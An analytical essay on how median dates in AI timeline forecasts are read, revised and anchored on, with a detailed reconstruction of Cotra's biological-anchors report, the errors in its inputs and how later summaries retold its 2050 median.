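# Median dates in AI forecasts: how they are repeated, revised and anchored on

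## What does a median date say, and what does it leave out?

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability or effect on the world. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted 2029 since 1999. Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, has given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, according to the short history in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

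Many newer forecasts come from funders, research groups and forecasting websites. Two of the best known are the 2020 biological-anchors report, which Ajeya Cotra drafted for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and the forecast on the website Metaculus for artificial general intelligence (AGI), very roughly AI that can do almost everything. Both spread probability over a wide range of years, but people mostly repeat them as a single year, such as 2050 for Cotra's report.

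The year given in an AI forecast is usually a median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Legg describes his 2028 as a median, but Kurzweil's 2029 is a plain prediction. Anyone who sees only the two years would think the two forecasters nearly agree.

### Reading a forecast as a curve

A forecast of when an event will happen can be drawn as a curve, with dates along the bottom and probability up the side. The curve's height at each date shows how likely the forecaster thinks it is that the event will have happened by then. The curve never falls, since anything that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2031. It may not reach 100%, because the forecaster may think the event might never happen.

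The usual summary figures all come from this cumulative curve. The 10th percentile is the date at which the curve reaches 10%, and the median, or 50th percentile, is the date at which it reaches 50%. The 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, which leaves a 1 in 10 chance that the event happens earlier and a 1 in 10 chance that it happens later or never. The mode, or modal year, is the single most likely year, when the curve rises most.

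Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 shows how far apart these readings can be. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. He forecast the arrival of what the group calls Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which would equal or surpass the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. His mode was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that TED-AI would exist by then. His median was December 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). His 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

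The same forecast, divided by US presidential term, gives 28% to the term that ends in January 2029, 35% to the next one, 13% to the one after that and 24% to dates after January 2037. Someone who heard "2028" and someone who heard "2030" would both have heard a correct figure, but neither could have guessed from it that Kokotajlo left almost a one in four chance for dates that late.

The mode falls before the median here because the distribution has a long right tail. Kokotajlo's cumulative probability rises from 10% to 50% in less than four years, then takes more than nineteen to reach 90%. The peak is among the early years, which are each fairly likely, but the many unlikely later years together hold enough probability to put the median after it. Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland had a still more lopsided forecast in December 2025 for the full automation of coding at an AI company, with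 a 10th percentile in mid-2027, a median in mid-2032 and a 90th percentile in 2085.

There are good reasons for AI forecasts to have this shape. AGI cannot arrive earlier than today, but there is no similar limit on how late it could arrive. Progress may also slow. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project pointed out that computing power and research staff grow more slowly further into the future, so the same uncertainty about how much progress is still needed covers more calendar years. In one simple version of the model in Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), the "effective compute" behind the largest training run (the computation used, multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms) grows about fivefold a year at first and later only about two and a half times. If a forecaster is unsure whether AGI needs another hundredfold increase,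 that uncertainty covers roughly three years at the early rate and five at the later one.

The far end of the tail is also the least firm part of a forecast. At the end of December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he saw a 6% chance of there still being no AGI in 2050. His early 2026 curve for TED-AI gives a more than 10% chance that it won't arrive by then. AGI and TED-AI may not be quite the same milestone, but the median would be much the same with either figure.

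Kokotajlo no longer holds this forecast. By April 2026, his median date for TED-AI was about a year and a half earlier, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). The early-2026 curve is still a good example because Kokotajlo published so much of it.

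### One median, two forecasts

Two forecasters can give the same median date but disagree about when the event is likely to happen. Suppose both say "ten years from now". One is sure that the event will happen between five and fifteen years from now and considers every date in that span equally likely. The other thinks a breakthrough could come at any time, with a constant chance of a little under 7% each year until it does, which gives a 50% chance that it comes within ten years.

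| | Evenly spread over years 5 to 15 | Same chance every year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 5 years | 0% | 29% |
| 10th percentile | 6 years | 1.5 years |
| Median | 10 years | 10 years |
| 90th percentile | 14 years | 33 years |
| Chance of still waiting after 20 years | 0% | 25% |

A government deciding whether to prepare for arrival within five years would get opposite answers from these two people, even though their medians are the same. Real forecasts resemble the second column. The philosopher Toby Ord, who argues for planning across the whole range, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in August 2026 that his median for transformative AI was 2038, but that he could not rule out its arrival within nine months.

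### Medians do not add up

Forecasters often break the future into steps, where AI first does A and some time later does B. In general, the median date for B is not the median date for A plus the median time from A to B.

Suppose that A will take one, two or nine years, each equally likely, and that the further step to B will also take one, two or nine years, however long A took. Each step has a median of two years, but the median time to reach B is ten years, not the four you get by adding the medians. This is because five of the nine equally likely combinations include at least one nine-year step, which brings the total to ten years or more.

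The median total also depends on whether the lengths of the steps are correlated. If the second step always took as long as the first, the only possible totals would be two, four and eighteen years, and the median really would be four. Whether AI's steps are correlated is disputed. In the AI Futures Project's model, early arrival tends to go with fast progress afterwards. Kokotajlo is not sure this is right, because by the time of a late arrival far more computing power would already have been built, which might make the following steps very quick.

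Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how the research group Epoch AI coded his model and ran it with 10,000 random draws of its inputs. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, carries uncertainty about the inputs through to the result. In the resulting *Monte Carlo analysis*, the median date for 20% automation is early 2038 and the median gap is 2.9 years. Adding them gives early 2041, but the median date for full automation is 2043. Medians need not add up, though some of the two-year difference may arise because the figures for the gap cover only runs that reach full automation by 2100, and 11% of runs do not.

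The shortcut can still be reasonable as a rough guide. Lifland used it in April 2025, when he added a year to his 2030 median for a "superhuman coder" to get a median for AGI. But the result was a judgement about AGI and did not follow from his coding forecast.

The same arithmetic applies when someone runs a model once, with a middling value for every input, and reports the answer as the model's median. In the invented example, two years for each step gives a total of four years, but the true median is ten. A single run can also overestimate the median. With Davidson's best guess for every input, his model took five years to get from 20% to full automation, while the Monte Carlo median was three.

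He traced the difference to two causes. His best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times the effective compute of 20% automation. But the total requirement for AGI is uncertain, and if it turns out to be low, the gap can't be that large. Ruling out the impossible combinations cut the median gap to about 2,000 times and the median duration to about four years. The second cause, the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy, cut the duration by roughly another year. The AI Futures Project now lists the "arrival date with median parameters" separately from the median arrival date because the two sometimes differ by a lot.

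### A date for what?

To interpret any of these figures, readers need to know what event the forecaster is predicting. The biological-anchors report forecast transformative AI (TAI), which Cotra defined as AI with an effect at least as large as the industrial revolution's. The AI Futures Project uses "AGI" on its charts to mean TED-AI, which is defined by ability. It has to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, whether or not anyone has put it to work.

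Either TED-AI or TAI could come first. Companies and governments might take years to make use of an AI that already outperformed their experts, in which case TED-AI would precede TAI. Or AI with some persistent gaps in its abilities might still transform the economy, and TAI would come first. So a TAI date of 2050 and a TED-AI date of 2030 do not directly contradict each other, and the twenty years between them do not measure how much two forecasters disagree. Forecasters can also define the same term differently. Ord's "transformative AI" is AI that could take over the world and that at least doubles the pace of scientific progress, which is a different test from Cotra's.

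The wording of the milestone can shift a median date by decades. According to the AI Futures Project, a 2023 survey of AI academics produced a median of 2047 for when unaided machines outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for when all human occupations become fully automatable. A headline could truthfully give either year as the date when experts expect AGI.

A forecast may also rest on a condition that the date does not show. Until the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some members assumed they did not. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then specified that the dates apply if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A reader who expects regulation to slow development should expect later dates than the group publishes, even if they agree about the technology.

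### Three things called anchoring

Once a date is in circulation, other people's estimates tend to gather around it. The usual word for this is "anchoring", and it covers at least three different things. (The "anchors" of Cotra's report are something else again, namely biological guesses at how much computation AI will need.)

In psychology, anchoring is a bias in which people shift their estimates towards a number they have already seen by more than it justifies as evidence. The clearest demonstration uses a number that provides no evidence. Anchoring on a published AI forecast is harder to test, because the forecast usually contains some information and a sensible reader should move towards it at least a little.

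Deference means moving your estimate towards someone else's because of who they are. It can be rational, and forecasters sometimes say they are doing it. In August 2026 Kokotajlo needed a figure for how fast AI's boost to programmers was growing. Surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months. He used five months, partly because two researchers he respects thought the true doubling time was longer.

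People also use a shared reference date because it is convenient, and they can organise much of their discussion around it without changing their beliefs. The AI 2027 scenario kept its year after Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post by a member of the team, explains that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and that it "would be annoying to change".

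When a forecaster's median moves closer to other people's, it is hard for outsiders, and sometimes for the forecaster, to tell whether the forecaster heard good arguments, deferred to those people or anchored on their numbers. Lifland's median for AGI went from 2038 to 2035 in the middle of 2024. He later could not remember exactly why, but thought it was at least partly because he had been spending time around people with shorter timelines. They could have influenced him in any of these three ways.

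### Did the year carry the model with it?

A single year is easy to remember and repeat, and it may be the only reason many people hear of a forecast with explicit assumptions. People can also remember the year instead of the assumptions. Citation counts can't show whether the best-known dates made people aware of the forecasts or replaced the assumptions behind them, so answering that requires other evidence.

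If headline years helped to spread the models, some people should have gone on from the year to the model behind it and quoted its interval, disputed particular inputs, or rebuilt it with their own. Davidson rebuilt the model in the biological-anchors report, which nobody could have done from its median year alone. He kept its distribution for how much training AGI would require, changed the treatment of spending and automation, and arrived at a median ten years earlier.

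If median years drew attention away from the models behind them, we would expect retellings to leave out the range and the milestone, and readers to treat the year as a deadline that refutes the forecast once it passes. We would also expect estimates to move towards the published year without any new argument. Even then, the year displaced the range only if people would have repeated the range had no year been published.

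A grant document that mentions a median date of 2050 shows that its author knew the date, but it doesn't show that the date influenced a forecast or decision. Better evidence would be a forecaster's estimates from before and after seeing the date, or a record of a budget or policy that changed because of it.

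## How did the biological-anchors report reach about 2050, and how sure was it?

Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether AI had a serious chance of transforming the world within ten to twenty years. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) instead asked a question that is easier to quantify, namely in which year a developer could afford enough computation to train a single "transformative model". She meant a model that would amount to transformative AI once many copies of it were at work. In a later interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, she made the comparison between transformative AI and the industrial revolution more concrete by describing an economy that doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

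Cotra's answer depends on two quantities, both measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic). One is the computation needed to train such a model, which falls as researchers find better algorithms. The other is the computation a developer can buy, which rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. The model becomes affordable in the year the two meet. Cotra was very unsure how much computation training would need, so she gave that quantity a probability distribution, which makes her forecast a curve rather than a single year.

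### How much computation would it take?

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra looked to biology for a comparison. She set out six hypotheses about how much computation the training would need with 2020 algorithms. Most start from her colleague Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which assumes that each synapse fires about once a second and that each firing counts as one to ten operations.

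The hypothesis that requires the least computation is that training resembles a human childhood. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. That was only ten times what DeepMind had used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. But AI systems need far more practice than people do (AlphaStar had the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes), so Cotra multiplied the brain estimate by a thousand, a choice she called somewhat arbitrary.

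At the other extreme, training might have to repeat all the work of evolution. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was something like a nematode worm, performing 10⁴ FLOP per second, and that 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. Over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, this comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The other four hypotheses build up the total from the size of the model and the amount of data it needs:

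training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. Cotra's central value was 10¹⁶, ten times the brain's, because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. D is the number of data points, which grows in proportion to the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training) raised to a power of about 0.8. H is the "effective horizon length", roughly how long the model has to act before it gets useful feedback.

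The horizon length H was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, but an animal whose only test is whether it reproduces gets one data point in a lifetime. She considered values from one second to several years plausible and split them into short, medium and long horizons. The medium range runs from about 17 minutes to 12 days, with a logarithmic midpoint of around nine hours, or 3 × 10⁴ seconds. Multiplying that by 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and about 10¹⁴ data points gives 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

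The table shows the weights from Cotra's report next to the medians in Epoch AI's visual summary of it. (The summary swaps the weights for short and long horizons.)

| Hypothesis | What training would resemble | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One person growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within minutes | 10³² | 20% |
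| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after months or years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More computation than any hypothesis predicts | not estimated | 10% |

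The lifetime median is higher than the sum above suggests because Cotra made a further adjustment. If training a transformative model took no more computation than training AlphaStar, which cost around $1 million, some company would probably have built one already. She therefore ruled out training requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one, and barely changed the others.

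The last row covers the possibility that every hypothesis is too low. Cotra wrote that 25% would also be defensible for this row, but that she did not see how anyone could defend 50% or more. She cautiously assumed that if every hypothesis is too low, transformative AI would not arrive this century.

Cotra told Filan that assigning the weights was the "most subjective and fraught part" of the work. When she weighted all six hypotheses equally, the median hardly moved, but the chances of arrival within five or ten years were quite different. She trusted the median more than any other result in the report, although Open Philanthropy cared more about the early years.

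### When could a developer afford it?

Cotra projected three trends from 2025. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion that year and that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest national economy, a limit she based on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a millionfold, and that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three and a half years, up to a limit that differed between hypotheses.

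The arithmetic for 2050 can be done by hand. AlphaStar's training run, at 10²³ FLOP for $1 million, implies that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. The price of compute halves twice by 2025, so a dollar then buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and it halves ten more times by 2050, when a dollar buys about 4 × 10²⁰. Spending reaches its ceiling in the early 2040s and then grows with the economy to roughly $500 billion in 2050, enough to buy 2 × 10³² FLOP. If the compute requirement has also halved every three years since 2025, it is about 300 times lower by 2050, so the developer has the equivalent of 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

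This is just above the median of the medium-horizon hypothesis. The three hypotheses that require less compute have a combined weight of 35%, and the medium one adds 30%, so the overall median falls near the middle of the medium one. So 2050 is roughly when a developer could afford to train a brain-sized network that gets its feedback after several hours. Running the model with one middling value for each input can miss the true median, but here the result is within a few years of it.

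### Why do some sources give 2050 and others 2052 or 2053?

The report's final part estimates a roughly 10% chance that the necessary computation will be affordable by 2032, rising to 17% by 2036, 50% by 2053 and 78% by 2100. The other 22% consists of the 10% reserve and the cases in which the hypotheses requiring more computation are right and that computation is still unaffordable in 2100. The 90th percentile therefore falls after 2100, and the 80% interval has no stated upper end.

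Epoch AI and the 2022 summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* both put the 10% and 50% points at 2031 and 2052. Both dates are one year earlier than in the report, which suggests a different convention for reading the same curve, such as counting to the start of a year instead of its end. A small difference in rounding is also enough to move the median by a year, because the curve is at about 47% in 2050 and gains only about one and a half percentage points a year.

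The 2050 date is Cotra's own forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. She rounded the model's median to avoid suggesting too much precision, and rounded its probability of arrival by 2036 down from 17% to 15%. She thought the model's near-term probabilities were too high because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and its long-term probabilities too low because researchers would probably have found other routes to transformative AI by then. Correcting for both left the median almost unchanged because the adjustments went in opposite directions.

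Cotra also ran the model with less and more favourable inputs. The median was 2090 in the conservative version and 2040 in the aggressive one. Each date is the median of a separate distribution, so the two are not the ends of a range around 2050.

### How one input moved the date by decades

When Cotra shared the report in September 2020, in a post called *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that its estimates were "very much in flux" and that many inputs were not pinned down. The speed at which algorithms improve turned out to be the most important input, and she had written in the report that she had spent the least time on that component.

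Cotra's main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much less computation later systems needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra suspected that the computation needed for a transformative model would fall more slowly, because researchers cannot optimise directly for a task that no system can yet perform. She therefore lengthened the halving time to two years or more. She expected many readers to disagree with the size of this adjustment, and some to want one in the other direction.

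Scott Alexander compared the report's assumptions with later measurements in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He took the measurements from a 2025 review by John Crox, who had used Epoch AI's data. Cotra had been close on spending and chip prices, but she had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Alexander argues that AlexNet was an easy target. By 2012 standards, most of the simple gains in recognising images had already been made, and efficiency improves much faster on tasks at the frontier.

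Multiplying the trends together gives the growth in effective compute. Astral Codex Ten puts the expected growth at 3.6 times a year and the measured growth at 10.7 times a year. Alexander describes the gap as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. If we assume for simplicity that growth is constant and the requirement is known, closing the gap takes about 22 years at the expected rate and about 12 years at the measured rate.

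Starting from 2020, however, 22 years leads to 2042, about ten years before the report's median. The 3.6 seems too high to summarize Cotra's assumptions. From 2025, her inputs multiply to only about 2.4 times a year (1.4 for spending and 1.3 each for prices and algorithms), and to less once spending reaches its ceiling. Alexander also gives 3.6 as the measured growth in physical computation alone, before any gain from algorithms, so he may have carried the number over from one comparison to the other. At 2.4 times a year, the gap takes about 32 years to close, which does lead to the early 2050s.

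| Assumed growth in effective compute | Years to gain a factor of a trillion | Year reached from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 times a year (Cotra's inputs from 2025) | 32 | 2052 |
| 3.1 times (the same, with AlexNet's 16-month halving time) | 24 | 2044 |
| 3.6 times (the review's figure for what forecasters expected) | 22 | 2042 |
| 5.5 times (Cotra's inputs, with measured algorithmic progress) | 16 | 2036 |
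| 10.7 times (all trends as measured) | 12 | 2032 |

On this rough calculation, Cotra's decision to slow down the AlexNet trend accounts for about eight years. Another eight come from the trend itself, which would have been too slow even without her adjustment. The last four or so come from faster growth in physical computation.

The best-known recalculation has a similar result. According to Astral Codex Ten, Crox put the newer growth figures into Davidson's successor to Cotra's model and also lowered the computation that AGI would require, on the evidence that AI could already automate something like 1–10% of AI research tasks. The date for AGI moved to 2030. That date therefore comes from two changes to a related model, rather than from replacing one number in the 2020 report.

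The error would have been hard to spot from the evidence available at the time. As late as 2022, Epoch AI warned that a well-known OpenAI analysis had overstated how fast training computation was growing, which was a reason to expect later dates. A few years of growth by a factor of 10.7 a year also don't show that the rate can last. Spending in particular can't multiply for long before it reaches a limit like the one Cotra set.

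### Could the method work at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, thought the whole approach was mistaken and better inputs would not fix it. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) opens with an imaginary conversation in which Moravec announces his 2010 date. Forecasters had been deriving dates from the brain's computing power for decades, and Yudkowsky saw Cotra's report as another attempt to do the same.

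His main argument is that the amount of computation used by brains or by evolution is almost no guide to how much engineers will need, because engineers will reach intelligence by a different route. How much they need depends on ideas nobody has had yet. Nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900, but many people could by 1920, and a steady yearly rate of improvement describes such a change poorly.

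Yudkowsky also argued that Cotra's dates were too late. If deep learning (training large neural networks, the approach behind today's AI) would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would have thirty years to find something better, and they probably would. He concluded that AI would arrive before 2050 whether or not deep learning produced it.

Cotra has an answer to the historical part of this criticism. She told Filan that earlier forecasters had estimated when a computer as powerful as the brain would be affordable, but had left out the computation needed to find the right program to run on it. Her six hypotheses are estimates of that computation. This explains why her dates are later than Moravec's, but it does not answer Yudkowsky's main objection, because the hypotheses are thirteen orders of magnitude apart and one can choose between them only by judgement.

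In a comment on Cotra's post, Daniel Kokotajlo defended the framework by comparing it to a climate model, into which people can put their own estimates. Someone who thinks AI is limited by data rather than computation can raise the computation requirement and have it fall more slowly. Kokotajlo thought the requirement was substantially lower than Cotra did. On this view, the biological hypotheses can be replaced, and Yudkowsky's objection applies only to one set of inputs.

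Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, gave a different defence in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard and still found the method useful. Training one enormous model is a brute-force way to get transformative AI. If even that becomes affordable by some date, a cleverer method might produce it sooner, so the date works as a loose upper limit.

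Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply in his essay, arguing that if the estimate tends to be too late, forecasters should expect AI sooner and move their own median earlier. Cotra did not move hers because she saw errors in both directions, including shortages of data and suitable training environments that could delay AI even when the computation was affordable. So 2050 was an upper limit for Karnofsky and a best guess for Cotra, and a reader who saw only the year could not tell which was meant.

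Events since 2020 have supported Cotra's method more than her date. In his Astral Codex Ten review, Alexander points out that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning and that progress has followed the growth in computation fairly smoothly. He also grants that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before 2050, though the reason turned out to be that deep learning advanced quickly. The closest thing to a new paradigm came in 2024, with models that use extra computation to reason before they answer, but Alexander considers this change too small to count. That is open to dispute, because Cotra's model includes only the computation used in training and so leaves out gains of this kind.

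The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist complained more narrowly that the model looks elaborate but depends on one or two inputs. He thought the decisive one was Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computation. If that fall continues indefinitely, developers will eventually be able to afford enough computation even to rerun evolution, and in his view the rest of the report adds little.

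Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions and that the model is still useful because it turns this one into a date. The hand calculation above also suggests that Moore's law is less dominant than Nostalgebraist thought. Between 2025 and 2050, cheaper chips contribute a factor of about 1,000, higher spending about 500 and better algorithms about 300. But Nostalgebraist was right that a few weakly supported inputs could decide the result. He mentioned the forecast of algorithmic progress in passing as another example, and that was the input that turned out to be wrong.

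### Was the range too narrow?

The 80% interval runs from the early 2030s to past 2100, but all of its width comes from uncertainty about how much computation training would take. For the computation available in each year, Cotra used a single figure. Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected to this in a 2022 review. He concluded that the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for quantities such as how long the price of computation takes to halve and the rate of algorithmic progress. He also guessed, correctly, that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed.

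Other people's values for these fixed inputs give very different dates. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, reran the model with forecasts made in a 2022 tournament by about thirty "superforecasters", people with strong records at predicting events. They expected spending to double every 8.4 years and prices to halve every 4.1 years, both much slower than Cotra had assumed. With Cotra's distribution for the requirement unchanged, the median moved from about 2050 to about 2090. The superforecasters' most aggressive inputs gave 2065, and their most conservative gave a date after 2100.

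The superforecasters' inputs did badly. They had expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, and Hadshar reported in 2023 that this was already too low. Still, a reader in 2022 could have found medians from 2040 to 2090 for the same model, depending on whose growth rates it used. The percentiles around 2050 did not reflect this disagreement. Cotra's aggressive and conservative versions reflected some of it, but even the aggressive median was ten years later than Crox's result.

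The early part of the curve depended heavily on the fixed inputs, as a rough calculation shows. With Cotra's inputs, the chance of being able to afford a transformative model by 2030 was about 8%. If effective compute instead grew from 10²³ FLOP in 2020 at the measured rate of 10.7 times a year, without the ceilings she put on algorithmic progress, it would reach 2 × 10³³ FLOP by 2030. That is past the medians of the three hypotheses that require the least compute, and it raises the chance to roughly one in three with the same hypotheses and weights.

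Faster growth also makes the choice of hypothesis less important. The short-horizon and long-horizon medians are five orders of magnitude apart. Growth of 2.4 times a year takes thirteen years to cross that gap, while growth of 10.7 times a year takes five. Cotra told Filan that most of the criticism she received was about the weights, but the growth rate moved the date further than most changes to the weights would have.

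The hypotheses at the two extremes affect the range more than the median. In his review, Alexander notes that they roughly cancel out, so keeping only the medium horizon barely changes the model's estimates. This is less reassuring about the tails than about the median, because much of the probability in the earliest and latest years comes from the lifetime and evolution hypotheses, the two that Cotra was most sceptical of. The 2022 post *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* called the report the most useful on the subject so far, but expressed doubt that its arguments should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much.

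Cotra told Filan in 2021 that her own distribution was somewhat wider than the model's, and that people should still be very uncertain after reading the report. But she thought the uncertainty outside the model was smaller than the uncertainty inside it, which covered about 22 orders of magnitude in the requirement. With hindsight, that was a mistake, at least for the years that mattered most to Open Philanthropy.

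The stronger evidence that the range was overconfident is that measured growth in algorithmic efficiency was far from the value used in the model, which included no uncertainty about it. The outcome cannot settle the question. Transformative AI in Cotra's sense has not arrived, and she gave an 8% chance that it would by 2030. Even if it did, about one in twelve events with that probability should happen.

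People would have learned more from the full range than from the median year alone. They would have seen that Cotra gave an 8% chance by 2030, which is enough to justify some preparation. They would still have assumed that the 8% accounted for everything she was unsure about, when it depended on a rate of algorithmic progress drawn mainly from one paper about image classifiers. Cotra warned about that rate in the text of the report, but neither the median nor the 80% interval reflects the warning.

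## What survived when the 2050 date was repeated?

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, posted in September 2020, Cotra asked people not to share the report widely "in a low-bandwidth way", for example by putting its key graphics on Facebook or Twitter. She explained that its conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view and that it might contain errors. She did not mention the risk that people would remember the 2050 date without its range.

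Anyone who wanted more than a graphic could easily get it. Cotra put the whole report in an online folder, along with her Python model. The research group Ought connected the model to Elicit, a forecasting tool, so that people could see the input values others had chosen.

More than 150 later posts and comments on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two sites where people discuss AI risk, link to Cotra's post. Some of their titles concern a single part of the model, such as the lifetime hypothesis, the effect of horizon length, or how bees learn compared with machines, so at least some readers looked at the inputs. Another title, from August 2022, mentions only the change in dates: "Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040". But people who link to a post are also the most likely to have read it, so summaries for a wider audience are a harder test of whether the details survived.

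### What seven retellings kept

Karnofsky wrote the main summary of Cotra's report for lay readers, *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). He gave his own one-sentence forecast in a companion post, and Epoch AI later quoted it in a review of timeline forecasts that also covered the report. Alexander summarised the report for Astral Codex Ten in 2022 and looked back on it there in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the report in a short history of earlier methods. Yudkowsky brought up the report in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), a post about Open Philanthropy's funding.

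These seven were not chosen at random. Their writers all work on AI forecasting or follow it closely, so they probably preserve more of a model than a newspaper would.

| Retelling | Median | Early probability | Far end | Definition of TAI | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, summary | About 2055 | Over 10% by 2036 | About 80% by 2100 | Replaced with his own | Yes, without growth rates |
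| Karnofsky's own forecast, in Epoch AI's review | About 2060 | Over 10% by 2036 | Two-thirds by 2100 | Term only | No |
| Astral Codex Ten, 2022 | 2052 | 10% by 2031 | Almost 80% by 2100 | Yes | Yes, with weights and growth rates |
| Epoch AI, on Cotra's report | 2052 | 8% by 2030 | 78% by 2100 | Merged with AGI | In outline |
| Yudkowsky, 2025 | "30 years later" | Only to dismiss such figures | No | Replaced with AGI | No |
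| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | 2050 | No | No | In a footnote | In outline |
| Astral Codex Ten, 2026 | 2050s | Under 10% for dates as early as people now expect | No | Replaced with AGI | Yes, with growth rates |

The medians reported for Cotra's forecast differ less than they seem to. Karnofsky's 2055 is three years later than the 2052 that Alexander and Epoch AI gave, but the probability rises by only about seven percentage points even over the five years from 2050 to 2055. His vagueness about the early years was a bigger problem. He gave "more than 10%" by 2036, which is correct but less precise than the model's 17% or Cotra's own 15%. Open Philanthropy had originally asked about this period.

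The summaries from the first few years all give at least three points on the curve. By 2025, other people were citing the report in their own histories and arguments, and the AI Futures Project gave only "a median of 2050". It spent a few sentences on Cotra and had no particular reason to describe the rest of a forecast it considered out of date.

How people wrote the figures down may also have affected which ones were repeated. Alexander put his three percentages in one sentence, and the text accompanying an audio version of his Astral Codex Ten essay repeats the whole sentence. Anyone copying only the median would have had to deliberately cut the other two figures.

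### The definition changed early

In the first lay summary, Karnofsky replaced Cotra's comparison to the industrial revolution with a focus on what he called PASTA, AI systems that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Cotra's test was a tenfold speed-up in economic growth, assuming that people used the AI everywhere it was profitable. AI that automated science might well have that effect, but the two claims are separate, and a reader of the summary would take the date as a forecast for PASTA.

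Later writers mostly said "AGI". The AI Futures Project wrote that Cotra had predicted AGI, but corrected this in a footnote. Epoch AI put every forecast in its review under the heading "TAI/AGI" and warned readers that the definitions differed.

The substitution affects whether 2050 now looks wrong. When Yudkowsky used the report as an example of bad timelines, one commenter replied by quoting Cotra's definition. The commenter thought a median of about 2050 was still reasonable for growth that fast, and expected such growth around 2045. Someone who had read only that Cotra predicted AGI in 2050 could not have made this argument.

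### The input that mattered most was the easiest to lose

All the longer retellings explain the central assumption, that transformative AI arrives roughly when someone can afford the computation to train it. Karnofsky was especially clear about its weaknesses. He pointed out that a developer also needs researchers, experiments and a way to give the AI a huge number of attempts at the task, and warned that the last of these might be prohibitively difficult. He also reported that some technical reviewers thought Cotra had overestimated how long and expensive those attempts had to be.

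But his summary gives no figure for how fast algorithms improve, the input that later proved least accurate and moved the date most. It mentions only that advances in hardware and software could make computing power cheaper. Epoch AI's review lists algorithmic progress among the inputs but doesn't give a rate either.

Karnofsky also wrote that the report modelled uncertainty in all of these quantities, but the growth rates in Cotra's main curve were fixed. In his post on bounding timelines, he did call her treatment of these trends very simple, with lots of room for improvement, but he did not expect better estimates to change the overall picture radically.

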